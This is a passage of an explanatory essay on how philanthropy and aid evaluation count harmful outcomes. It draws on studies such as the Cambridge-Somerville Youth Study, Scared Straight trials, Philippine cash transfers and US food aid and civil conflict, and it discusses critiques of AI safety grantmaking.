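# How Philanthropy and Aid Evaluation Count Harmful Outcomes, and What AI Safety Funders Could Learn

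## What counts as a harmful outcome, as opposed to a failed program?

Foundations, government aid agencies and charities pay for programs meant to improve people's lives, such as job training, malaria nets and mentoring for teenagers. Some of these programs have no detectable effect, and others leave people worse off than if the program had never run. People often call both kinds failures, but a program that does nothing only wastes money. A harmful program hurts more people the longer it runs, and expanding it increases the harm.

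Suppose a charity mentors teenagers who already have one conviction, and 30% of such teenagers reoffend within two years without any program. If 30% of the mentored teenagers also reoffend, the program failed to reduce crime. If 38% reoffend, it caused harm, because there are 80 more reoffenders per 1,000 participants than there would have been without it. The charity's staff would have trouble noticing this harm, since in both cases they see most of their teenagers stay out of trouble and a minority get arrested again. They never see the 30% figure, because it describes teenagers they didn't mentor.

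The 38% case is a harmful outcome, meaning a result that leaves someone worse off than they would have been without the program. It is also a backfire, because the program worsened what it was meant to improve. The best-known real case is Scared Straight, a program of American prison visits meant to frighten teenagers out of crime. An evaluation has a null result when it detects no effect in either direction.

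### Measuring against what would have happened

All of this depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the program. Nobody can observe it directly, and a poor comparison gives a misleading result. If the charity compared its 38% reoffending rate with the 45% rate in a rougher city nearby, it would report a success.

A randomized trial provides a better stand-in. The evaluator takes 1,000 eligible teenagers and draws lots to decide which 500 get a mentor. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a later gap in reoffending comes from either the mentoring or chance.

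The size of that gap is the effect size. Here it is 8 percentage points, or a rise of about 27% over the original rate. Many studies report it as an odds ratio instead. The odds of reoffending are 38 to 62 (0.61) with the program and 30 to 70 (0.43) without it, and dividing one by the other gives 1.43. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and for a bad outcome like crime anything above 1 points towards harm. (It does not mean that 43% more teenagers reoffended, which is a common misreading.)

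Chance could also produce a gap between the groups. With 500 teenagers in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the 8-point gap runs from about 2 to 14 points. The method used to calculate this range would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5 times in 100 when the program had no effect. Here the probability is below 1 in 100.

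The size of the trial matters a great deal:

| Teenagers in each group | Reoffend without program | Reoffend with program | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 30% | 30% | 0 (−6 to +6) | Null result |
| 500 | 30% | 38% | +8 (+2 to +14) | Significant harm |
| 100 | 30% | 38% | +8 (−5 to +21) | Null result |

The small trial in the last row found the same 8-point gap, but the gap can't be distinguished from chance. Even the exact tie in the top row is compatible with a rise of several points. A null result therefore reflects what the evaluation was able to detect and doesn't prove that a program is harmless.

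### Failure without harm

Foundations have usually discussed failure as the absence of benefit. In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Failure in Philanthropy*, the public policy scholar Peter Frumkin called failed grants constructive if they teach something and unconstructive otherwise. His example of a constructive failure is a set of job-training programs for minority single mothers that the Rockefeller Foundation funded in four American cities from 1982 to 1988. The programs enrolled 3,965 women, and evaluators randomly assigned applicants to an offer of services or a control group. After 30 months, three of the four programs had made no significant difference to earnings or welfare dependency.

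Women in the control group could look for help elsewhere, and presumably some found it. The trial therefore compared the Rockefeller programs with ordinary life in that city, including whatever other services it offered. This is the right comparison for a funder deciding whether to pay. By this standard, a program can harm its participants by keeping them from something better that they would have found on their own.

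Frumkin's example of an unconstructive failure is Families for a Better Life, a Chicago program that Oprah Winfrey funded to move 100 families out of public housing and off welfare. It spent $1.3 million and served seven families, two of whom dropped out. Three of the remaining five left public housing. The program released no systematic outside evaluation. Even the label "null result" fits it poorly, because nobody compared those families with similar ones who got no help.

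Frumkin's scheme has no category for a program that made people worse off. A foundation that adopted it could classify a well-documented harmful outcome as a "constructive failure" because the foundation had learned something from it. That label would not show that the program had harmed people.

### Who bears the harm

Participants are the obvious place to look. In the example they are the teenagers who acquired a second conviction because of the mentoring.

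Their crimes also have victims, and harm to people a program did not serve is called third-party harm. A trial that follows only participants and controls will miss most of it. A job-placement scheme causes the same kind of harm when its graduates take vacancies that other unemployed people would have filled. The trial records the participants' gain in employment but has no data on the people who lost out.

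A charity can also do harm by leaving. Suppose the city closes its own youth service when the charity arrives, and the charity leaves three years later. Teenagers then have neither service and are worse off than if the charity had never come. If the city had never had a youth service, the charity's departure would disappoint them but leave them no worse off than if it had never come. Whether an exit counts as harm depends on what the program displaced and what people gave up because they expected it to last.

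It is better to count the lost alternative use of the money separately from harm. A million dollars spent on useless mentoring might have bought malaria nets, and somebody may have died for lack of one. In some cases this loss may be larger than any direct damage. But if every forgone benefit counted as harm, every grant except the best one available would be harmful, and the word would no longer distinguish the programs that hurt people. A program causes harm if someone would have been better off without it, assuming the funder's other spending stayed the same. A charity that hires nurses away from a public clinic does cause third-party harm, because it takes away care that patients already had.

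### Unintended, unforeseen, gross and net

An unintended effect is any effect that was not a goal of the program. It can be good or bad, and the planners may have predicted it. An unforeseen effect is one that nobody predicted. If a dam builder knows that the reservoir will flood a village but doesn't want it to, the flooding is unintended but not unforeseen. People often treat the two words as synonyms, which makes planners seem less responsible than they are, because "unintended consequences" sounds like bad luck even when the planners predicted them.

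Gross harm is the total damage a program does to the people it hurts. The net effect is the benefit to everyone else minus that harm. A trial's headline number is a net effect, so it can hide gross harm. In the version of the mentoring program where 30% reoffend with or without a mentor, mentoring may have changed nobody, or, among 1,000 teenagers, it may have kept 100 out of trouble and pushed another 100 into it. The average is the same in both cases, and it is consistent with any number harmed from 0 to 300. In the version where 38% of mentored teenagers reoffend, the number harmed is between 80 and 380. The trial can't narrow these ranges by itself, because nobody can observe the same teenager both with and without a mentor.

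Breaking the results down by group helps somewhat, if the evaluator has a good idea of which groups to compare. *Cures That Harm* (McCord, 2003) gives examples of crime prevention programs that harmed some participants despite being well designed and well executed. The usual question of whether a program "works or not" doesn't distinguish programs that hurt people from those that simply had no effect.

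### Who evaluates, and by what standard

Several kinds of institution evaluate philanthropy and aid. Foundations decide whether to evaluate their own grants. Philanthropy Roundtable points out that their endowments protect them from the consequences of poor decisions, and that applicants keep coming regardless. Government aid agencies commission evaluations of the projects they pay for, and development banks such as the World Bank have evaluation offices that review their lending. Charity evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends global health programs to donors, estimate how much good a charity does per dollar. Academic reviewers pool the results of all the trials of one type of program, which can reveal an effect too small for any single trial to detect.

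Aid agencies share a written standard from the Development Assistance Committee, a forum for many of the largest aid donors within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). OECD's *Evaluation Criteria* (2019) defines six things an evaluation can examine: relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency, impact and sustainability. Impact is the extent to which a program has produced, or is likely to produce, "significant positive or negative, intended or unintended, higher-level effects". OECD's later guidance, *Applying Evaluation Criteria Thoughtfully*, repeats the definition.

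Whether an outcome is positive or negative is separate from whether it was intended, so there are four combinations. An outcome can even be both negative and intended, as when a land reform is designed to take land from its current owners.

The older definition, from 2002, already included harm, since it covered positive and negative effects, direct or indirect, intended or unintended. The 2019 revision added "higher-level" and dropped "direct and indirect", because effectiveness already covers direct effects. As a result, an evaluator who looks for harm only under "impact" will miss some of it. The extra reoffending in the mentoring example is a direct result, so it belongs under effectiveness, which in the 2019 text includes "any differential results across groups". Lasting distrust of social workers in the neighbourhood would belong under impact. The lost alternative use of the money comes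 under efficiency, which compares a program with "feasible alternatives", and sustainability covers whether the net benefits will continue.

The vocabulary can also make harm harder to recognize. During the consultation on the new text, some people objected to the word "beneficiaries" because it assumes that people benefit. The OECD kept the word and defined it in a footnote as those who benefit directly or indirectly.

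Evaluators may give any of the criteria less attention, or leave it out, depending on their purpose, data and budget. In practice, they often give unintended effects little attention. *Assessing International Development Cooperation* (2021) examined all 644 evaluations of Dutch development aid from 2000 to 2020 and found that only about one in six considered such effects carefully.

### Hits-based giving and AI safety

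Some philanthropy has goals that make a trial impossible. Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed enormously. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, described this approach in 2016 and said it was open to supporting work more than 90% likely to fail. It gave the example of a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and another of the same size that has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder regards the two as equally promising because both prevent 500 deaths on average.

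That illustration counts a failed project as having zero impact, and a chance of doing damage would change the result. The 2016 post recommends asking how much harm a project could do if it were misguided, and it notes that its historical examples of "hits" illustrate the size of an impact, whether or not the impact was good. The current version, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, says that nearly all ambitious grants carry some chance of a negative outcome and that the worst case should be acceptable. Yet the disappointments it lists are all shortfalls rather than harms: malaria research that hasn't yet saved lives, pandemic advocacy that didn't win most of the proposed funding, and science projects that stalled.

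Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a major source of AI safety philanthropy, meaning private grants intended to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has worked in the field since 2015 and, together with its main donors, has given over $4 billion across all causes. When a goal is as hard to measure as lowering the probability of a global catastrophe, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative judgment.

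Critics say some AI safety grants sped up the AI development they were supposed to make safer. Their most prominent target is Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI, which came with a seat on the company's board. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, an essay from the time, argued that OpenAI presented short-term work on AI capabilities as a path to safe superintelligence, and so drew attention and money away from the real problem. Other critics later argued that the grant helped start a race, while defenders answer that a more safety-minded company would be worth a slight acceleration. defun (2024), in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, made a similar complaint about grants for testing AI agents, at least two of which went to professors who were building such agents. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, raises a possible conflict of interest,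 suspecting that some of the main donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. None of this establishes that any grant did harm, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the money. If the critics are right, though, the OpenAI grant backfired, and most of the people it put at greater risk had no part in it.

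## Which social programs left people worse off, and how common is that?

The mentoring charity in the example above has a real predecessor, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard professor of medicine and social ethics, designed the program in the 1930s to give boys in two Massachusetts cities years of friendship and practical help. He also planned a comparison group, which made the study the first randomized trial in criminology. A follow-up in the 1970s concluded that the program had harmed the boys, and criminologists have since used it as the standard example of well-meant harm, although the evidence for that harm is weaker than its reputation suggests.

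### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

Cabot had read research in which 80% of the men who passed through a Massachusetts reformatory reoffended. He thought reform came too late and wanted to reach boys before they got into serious trouble. Schools, churches, welfare agencies and the police referred almost 2,000 boys to him. According to *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022), psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 variables and sorted them into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get a counselor. The study included "average" boys as well as "difficult" ones so that taking part wouldn't mark a boy as a delinquent.

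Services began in June 1939. Counselors visited each treated boy about twice a month, for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys in reading and arithmetic, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. They also sent nearly half the boys to summer camp. The control boys got no special services. Wartime shortages led the staff to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942, and the program ended in 1945. Researchers have followed those 506 boys ever since.

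The early results showed no clear effect. By 1948, 96 of the original 325 treated boys had appeared in court, against 92 of the 325 controls. In 1956, when the remaining 506 were aged 22 to 30, 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, although the treated men had slightly fewer convictions in total (315 against 344). Chance could easily have produced differences this small.

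Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, traced the men again in the 1970s. By 1976 she had found records for 480 of the 506. Two-thirds of the treated men who answered her questionnaire said the program had helped them, but the records didn't support this. In an interview replayed on Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts*, McCord recalled that the results surprised her so much that she redid the whole analysis.

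Gottfredson (2010), in *Deviancy training*, sets out what McCord reported in 1978:

| Outcome | Treated men | Control men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convicted of any crime | Equal numbers | Equal numbers |
| At least two crimes, among men with a record | 78% | 67% |
| Had died | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Treated for alcoholism | 7% | 8% |
| Treated in a mental hospital for another illness | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| White-collar or professional job (self-reported) | 29% | 43% |

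Treated and untreated men are tied in several of these rows, but other findings did show harm. The treated men who died had done so six years earlier on average, and treated men reported more alcoholism and stress-related illness. By 1979 McCord also had evidence that more of them had died before the age of 35. The popular account is more dramatic, with her son saying on the radio program that treated men did significantly worse on all seven main measures, including how long they lived.

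McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and some would differ by chance. All the significant differences favored the control group, which is harder to explain by chance. But this is weaker evidence than it would be if the outcomes were unrelated, since a man who drinks heavily, for example, is also more likely to lose a good job.

A more serious doubt is whether the two groups were alike to begin with. Gottfredson notes that the staff tossed a coin separately for only 12 pairs and arranged most of the others in about 45 sets, with one toss deciding each set. With fewer tosses, chance is less likely to even out the groups.

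In 1942, staff cut the number of boys in the study. Welsh and colleagues attribute the cut to gas rationing and similar shortages, and say staff considered factors such as travel distance and how cooperative a boy was. According to Gottfredson, staff mainly retired treated boys who had "relatively few needs", along with their matched controls, which would bias the comparison against the counseling. Suppose that in ten pairs, three treated boys and three controls are thriving, all in different pairs. If staff drop the pairs with a thriving treated boy, the remaining seven pairs include three thriving controls but no thriving treated boys. The counseling would then look harmful even if it had done nothing. After the actual cut, 19 of 20 background measures favored the controls, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

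The cut can't explain everything, because in the 1948 results for all 325 pairs, the program group already had more charges than the control group (264 versus 216). But that difference wasn't significant either.

### Did the harm last?

Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, re-examined the claim that the program had shortened lives. By then any survivors were in their mid-80s or older. The researchers traced 488 of the 506 men and compared the 235 pairs in which they had found both men. In those pairs, 220 treated men and 210 controls had died. The treated men's risk of having died was 1.05 times the controls' (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). In the full groups, 18 treated men and 14 controls had died before age 40, a difference that is also well within the range of chance.

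Once nearly everyone in a study has died, the timing of deaths is much more informative than the number. Treated men died at an estimated 1.18 times the rate of controls over the whole period, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. The median age at death was 69 for treated men and 70 for controls.

Welsh and colleagues could not detect that the harm seen in middle age had persisted, but this is a weaker finding than their conclusion that it did not persist. Their interval runs from a slightly lower death rate to one 41% higher, which is evidence against a large effect on lifespan but not against a modest one.

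It is still unclear whether the program affected the men's criminal behavior. In 2022 the research team was still comparing their criminal records into old age. *The Longitudinal‐Experimental Design and the Development and Prevention of Criminal Offending* (Welsh, 2025) used data that the team had already analyzed. So far, the study of these men shows that more than five years of help did no detectable good, and it gives some reason to suspect harm.

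### Deviancy training

McCord first suggested four explanations. The boys may have absorbed values from their counselors that clashed with those at home. They may have come to depend on help that then stopped, or to see themselves as people who needed help. Or the program may have raised hopes that adult life didn't meet. When she tested these ideas, she found some support only for the last, since treated men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages.

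Her later explanation, deviancy training, became much more influential. In deviancy training, young people reward each other's bad behavior. For example, a boy brags about stealing, his friends laugh, and he learns that stealing earns him respect. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When interventions harm*, argued that programs can cause this by putting troubled teenagers together. In Cambridge-Somerville, most help was one-to-one, but the boys who went to summer camp spent plenty of time together. Treated boys who went to camp once did no worse than their matched controls. Among those who went more than once, bad outcomes were more common than among their controls, by a ratio of about ten to one.

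That ratio doesn't prove that the camps caused harm, because boys weren't randomly assigned to them. Counselors chose who went, and they could have sent the boys who were already in the most trouble. Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth* ("iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment), add that high-risk boys didn't dominate the camps, which counts against the idea that grouping them together causes the harm. They also note that the bad outcomes included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which boasting at camp is unlikely to cause.

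Poulin, Dishion and Burraston tested groups more directly in a later trial. They followed high-risk teenagers whom a program had placed in therapy groups, and found that smoking and teacher-reported delinquency rose over three years. Teenagers who had started with little delinquency seemed especially vulnerable. Weiss and colleagues reply that several of these results only approached statistical significance, and that breath tests, which are more reliable than asking teenagers whether they smoke, showed no significant difference. They also ran 18 new tests on pooled data from many studies of group treatment, and 17 did not support the idea that groups do harm.

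Both sides accept that friends teach each other bad behavior, but they disagree about whether a program adds much to it. Weiss and colleagues argue that troubled teenagers already spend far more time with troubled friends than with any therapy group, so an extra hour a week changes little. They acknowledge the counterargument that a group run by adults may give teenagers an authority to defy together. In Gottfredson's study of after-school programs, peers rewarded each other's talk of rule-breaking more often during loosely structured activities, and having more adults in the room didn't cancel the effect. Some of the most capable group leaders encouraged such talk.

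Programs can also do harm without bringing participants together in groups. In the early 1980s, schools in Charleston, South Carolina, randomly assigned 1,161 struggling students to individualized tutoring and counseling or to a control group. Gottfredson found that 76% of the twelfth-graders in the program graduated, compared with 42% of those in the control group. But students in the program reported more drug involvement, and at one of the seven schools 30% of program students withdrew, compared with 17% of controls. Staff at that school couldn't state the principles that were supposed to guide the program and seem to have followed their own theories.

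### Scared Straight

The evidence against Scared Straight is much stronger. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began describing prison to visiting groups of teenagers, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, and more than 30 other places copied the program.

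The documentary had no comparison group. In a randomized trial of the same New Jersey program, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison committed no new recorded offense over six months, so a high success rate was likely even without the program. Among those who did visit, only 59% committed no new recorded offense.

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, found nine trials of prison visits, covering 946 young people in eight American states. Seven of the trials had data that the reviewers could pool:

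| Trial | Young people | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | 227 | 0.69 offenses each | 0.47 offenses each | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 160 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
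| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |

Only two of the seven studies found statistically significant harm, so someone reading them one at a time would count five null results. But all seven odds ratios are above 1, the direction of harm. If the visits had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 128.

The pooled odds ratio for reoffending is 1.68 (interval 1.20 to 2.36) if the reviewers assume a single true effect, or 1.72 (1.13 to 2.62) if they let the effect vary between programs. If 30% of a group would reoffend without a prison visit, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that about 42% would reoffend after one.

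Two of the pooled trials had serious flaws. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies referring teenagers failed to follow the random assignment. Leaving that trial out lowers the pooled odds ratio to 1.47, which is still statistically significant. In the 1979 Michigan trial, researchers dropped teenagers who didn't turn up. Leaving that trial out raises the ratio to 1.96, and leaving out both gives 1.68. The reviewers couldn't pool two more of the nine trials because they didn't report usable reoffending rates, but their evaluators found no effect.

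The reviewers couldn't establish why the visits backfired, because none of the trials was set up to test an explanation. James Finckenauer, who ran the New Jersey trial, suggested that some boys took the intimidation as a dare and went out to prove they weren't scared.

Such programs continued anyway. They cost little (less than $1 per participant in Maryland), appeal to people who believe in getting tough on crime, and let prisoners do something useful. When the California trial produced bad results, officials ended the evaluation and kept the program. Illinois passed a law in 2003 requiring Chicago's schools to identify students at risk of crime and offer them prison tours. A later television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, became the highest-rated show in its channel's history.

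Arnold Shapiro, who produced both the original documentary and the series, objects that the trials are too old to describe today's programs. He has a point, since the newest of the nine dates from 1992. But Petrosino and colleagues found no sign that results had improved between 1967 and 1983, and they think anyone running a new version should have to show it is different. They also expect public agencies to hesitate to fund another trial, because so many researchers already believe the program is harmful. Defenders can therefore keep saying that the modern version is untested.

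### Harm in ordinary schools

Two larger and more recent trials involved ordinary schoolchildren. Many sites in Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten program had more applicants than places and made offers at random, so researchers at Vanderbilt University could compare children who were offered a place with those who weren't. In 2022, Kelley Durkin, Mark Lipsey and colleagues reported results for 2,990 children from low-income families. The children offered a place were ahead at the end of pre-kindergarten, but by sixth grade they had lower test scores, worse attendance, more disciplinary offenses and more special education placements than the control group.

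Some control children had gone to other preschools or to Head Start, the federal program for poor families, so part of the harm may come from the state program drawing children away from these alternatives. The result also may not apply to pre-kindergarten elsewhere. Guthrie Gray-Lobe, Parag Pathak and Christopher Walters studied admission lotteries for public preschools in Boston and found no lasting effect on test scores, but children who won places were more likely to go to college than those who didn't.

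The other trial tested mindfulness lessons in 85 British schools with 8,376 pupils, most of them aged 11 to 13. In 2022 Willem Kuyken and colleagues reported that the lessons had done no better than normal teaching on depression risk, behavior or wellbeing a year later. In a companion analysis, Jesus Montero-Marin and colleagues found that the pupils who most needed help, those already at risk of mental health problems, had slightly worse depression and wellbeing scores if they had taken the lessons. They judged the differences too small to matter clinically, and comparisons within subgroups easily produce false alarms.

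### How often does this happen?

We can't tell how common harm is from famous cases, because people remember those cases for being harmful. Welsh and Rocque (2014) made the first systematic count in *When crime prevention harms*, using 15 reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, an international network that pools research on social policy. The reviews covered 574 studies of crime prevention programs, with 645 estimated effects. Of those effects, 232 (36%) were significant reductions in crime, 391 (61%) were not significant, and 22 (3.4%) were significant increases.

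Some of those 22 must be false alarms. When a program has no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold still finds significant harm about 2.5% of the time, and significant benefit equally often. If all 645 true effects were zero, chance would produce about 16 harmful results on average (645 × 0.025), and 22 or more about one time in ten.

But the true effects can't all be zero, because chance would then have produced only about 16 helpful results too, and there were 232. A program that really reduces crime will hardly ever show significant harm by chance. If only 300 of the 645 true effects were zero, chance would account for seven or eight of the harmful results, leaving about 14 unexplained.

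Unfair comparisons could explain some of those 14. By Welsh and Rocque's coding, only three of the 22 harmful results came from randomized experiments: two Scared Straight trials and a school anti-bullying program in Texas. In the other 19, evaluators compared groups that weren't randomly assigned. If judges send higher-risk offenders to a boot camp than to probation, the boot camp will seem to cause crime. The same problem could have inflated the 232 good results.

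The count can also be too low. Take the mentoring program that raises reoffending from 30% to 38%. A trial with 100 teenagers in each group would detect that harm only about 22 times in 100. Suppose 65 of the 645 effects were harms of this size, and every trial was this small. About 14 would show up as harmful and the other 51 would count as null results. Adding the seven or eight false alarms brings the total to 22, exactly what Welsh and Rocque found. A true rate of 10% would therefore fit their count. So would a rate of about 2%, if the harms were large enough for every study to detect. (Real studies varied in size, so neither figure is an estimate.)

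Scared Straight is an example of this undercount. The two trials that found significant harm are among the 22, but the other five are among the 391 null results, even though the pooled evidence suggests that the visits were generally harmful.

Missing studies distort the count further. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from unpublished work such as dissertations and government reports, which Campbell reviewers deliberately search for. Other harmful results were probably never released. McCord described two types of program, one using court volunteers and the other offering healthy group activities, whose evaluations had appealing designs but no published results. She also wrote that editors sometimes reject harmful findings because they see no constructive value in them. Michigan officials found in 1967 that 43% of visiting boys reoffended, compared with 17% of the others, but gave the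 result little attention in their own report. But null results go missing too, and finding more of them would make harm look rarer.

Such a count also excludes some harm by design. Welsh and Rocque looked only at crime, usually with one result per study, and used the latest follow-up available. A program that reduced theft but increased drinking would appear as a success. But at least 10 of the 22 studies with a harmful result also had null or good results on other outcomes, so those programs may not have been harmful overall. Cambridge-Somerville isn't in the count because none of the 15 reviews included it.

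The share of studies that found harm varies widely by type of program. Two of the seven Scared Straight studies found significant harm, as did five of 32 boot camp studies. None of the 20 mentoring studies did, which suggests that the harm found in Cambridge-Somerville is not typical of mentoring. Drug courts, which send offenders to supervised treatment, had harmful results in five of 154 studies. Welsh and Rocque blame poor implementation for those five, because drug courts reduce reoffending on average. But with that many studies, chance and uneven comparisons may be enough to explain a few harmful results.

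Null results are far more common than harmful ones. In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi half-jokingly proposed an "iron law" of evaluation, that large social programs should be expected to have no net effect on average. That average would be zero if every program did nothing, or if half of them helped people and the other half did equal damage.

The results of American education trials come close to Rossi's prediction. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a nonprofit that promoted randomized trials, counted the results of trials commissioned by the federal Institute of Education Sciences. It left out trials with major flaws and found positive effects for 7 of the remaining 77 programs, or 9%. It put the other 70 into a single category of weak or no positive effects, so the tally doesn't show how many left students worse off.

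## How has aid harmed people, and how strong is the evidence?

Nearly all the trials described so far followed the people a program was trying to help. Aid to poor countries can also harm people outside the program by changing food prices in a village, the length of a war or a government's policy. Researchers have tried to measure this third-party harm with methods ranging from randomized trials to archival research and forecasts.

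### Cash transfers and the price of eggs

The Philippine government's Pantawid program pays poor families whose children attend school and health checks. In the program's early years, a randomized trial determined which villages got it. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) uses that trial to compare young children whose families received nothing in the program villages with similar children in villages without the program.

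Stunting (being far too short for one's age) was 11 percentage points, or 34%, more common among the neighbors' children in the program villages. This implies an increase from about 32 children in 100 to about 43. The effect was still there two and a half years after the program began.

Filmer and colleagues think food prices were responsible. The transfers raised the total income of a program village by about 15%, and families with more money bought more eggs. Eggs break and spoil, so traders can't easily bring in more from elsewhere, and the price rose for everyone, including families that received no transfer. Rice and sugar are easy to store and transport, so their prices should not have changed, and the estimated change for both was 0.0%.

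In *Cash Transfers and Inflation*, a review of 12 studies, Allen and Gentilini (2025) point out a weakness in the price evidence. Across all the villages, egg prices rose by an average of only 1.7% (95% interval −1.0% to 4.4%), so they may not have risen at all. The rise was significant (6.0%) only in villages where more than 65% of households qualified for transfers. Allen and Gentilini describe the extra stunting as a result for those villages, but Filmer and colleagues report it for program villages in general, with larger effects in remote villages and in those where the transfers added most to income. If stunting also increased where egg prices hardly rose, egg prices can't fully explain it.

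Even 6% seems a small price rise for such a large effect on growth. Perishable foods other than eggs may also have become more expensive. A national survey did show higher prices for perishables where more households qualified, but that comparison wasn't randomized. The program could also have strained something other than the food supply. Allen and Gentilini mention an Indonesian program that paid pregnant women if a doctor or midwife delivered the baby, after which midwives raised their prices by 10%.

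Because assignment was random, the comparison of the children's heights is still sound, whatever explains the gap. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the program stunted some children than that egg prices were the reason.

Other cash programs have affected neighbors differently. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The money came to over 15% of the local economy, an increase similar in size to the Philippine one. Prices rose by 0.1% on average, and households that received nothing consumed more because recipients spent their money at local businesses. When several of the same economists later allowed for the possibility that higher prices had spread to the comparison villages, their estimate rose to 1.3%, which is still small.

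The World Bank (2019) reports that a social fund in Malawi left neighbors who didn't participate with less secure access to food. Researchers looked for price rises that might explain this and didn't find any. The Bank has publicized both this finding and the Philippine one.

Cash aid still benefits the people who receive it, on average. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 programs that gave cash without conditions and found clear average gains on ten of thirteen outcomes, including income, food consumption and school enrollment.

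Whether Pantawid did more harm than good to children's growth depends on how many children it helped and how many it harmed. In a village with 100 young children, 65 of them in families that receive the money, an 11-point rise in stunting among the other 35 would mean about four more stunted children. To offset that, the program would have to cut stunting among recipients by about six points. Stephen Kidd, who writes for the consultancy Development Pathways, argues that it did not. He adds that about 45% of the families who should qualify receive nothing because the formula used to identify the poor misses them, and he thinks much of the harm falls on their children.

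### Food aid and civil war

Aid workers have long complained that armed groups live off aid. During the Nigerian civil war of the late 1960s, the leader of the Biafran rebels let food in only on his own planes, charged aid agencies for the space and filled the remaining space with weapons. In Somalia in the early 1990s, looters took somewhere between 20% and 80% of food shipments. In the camps for Rwandan refugees in 1994, militia leaders taxed the people who received food aid.

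Such accounts are good evidence of theft, but it is harder to tell from them whether the aid prolonged the wars or whether the worst cases are typical. Nunn and Qian (2014) tried to measure the average effect in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*.

A simple comparison of countries with and without food aid can't show whether the aid causes war. War causes hunger, and hunger attracts aid, so countries at war could receive more food even if the food were harmless. Donors also pull out of some wars because the work is too dangerous, which biases the comparison the other way. In Nunn and Qian's data, the simple correlation between food aid and conflict was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

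Nunn and Qian avoided this problem by using American wheat harvests. The US government bought wheat from farmers at a set price, so a good year left it with a surplus, and it shipped much of that surplus abroad as aid the following year. Good weather on American farms has no obvious way to prolong a war in Africa except through the food aid. Some countries received American food aid in almost every year from 1971 to 2006, and others seldom did. Using data from 125 countries, they tested whether conflict rose more after large harvests in the regular recipients than in the rare ones.

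Economists call the harvest an instrument, meaning something that changes the amount of aid but should affect conflict only through the aid. The estimate is the harvest's effect on conflict divided by its effect on aid. Suppose that after a large harvest, a regular recipient gets an extra 4,000 tons of food and its chance of conflict that year rises by one percentage point. The estimate would then be that each extra 1,000 tons raises the chance of conflict by a quarter of a percentage point.

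Nunn and Qian found that each additional 1,000 tons of food aid, worth about $275,000, raised a country's rate of conflict by a quarter of a percentage point. For a country with average food aid and the average rate of conflict (17.6% of years), 10% more aid would raise that rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The aid made existing wars last longer, mainly small civil conflicts with fewer than 1,000 combat deaths a year, but didn't seem to start new ones.

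If the same estimate applied to all of an average country's food aid, the aid would account for about seven percentage points, or roughly 40%, of the conflict there. An estimate based on modest changes in aid might not hold for removing it entirely, but an effect this large is a reason to check the method.

Christian and Barrett (2022) did so in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* and found a problem with the harvests. Nunn and Qian had 36 years of data, but the years were not independent observations, since each year's value of the instrument had a correlation above 0.9 with the previous year's. American wheat production rose slowly, peaked and then declined, and so did conflict in the developing world. Two trends this slow can line up by coincidence.

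Worldwide sales of music cassettes rose and fell along much the same curve. Christian and Barrett replaced wheat with cassette sales in a simpler version of the test, which left out the comparison between regular and rare recipients. With cassette sales, the test appeared to show that food aid causes war. The estimate was 2.7 times its standard error, which is statistically significant, while the estimate with wheat was only 1.5 times its standard error, which isn't.

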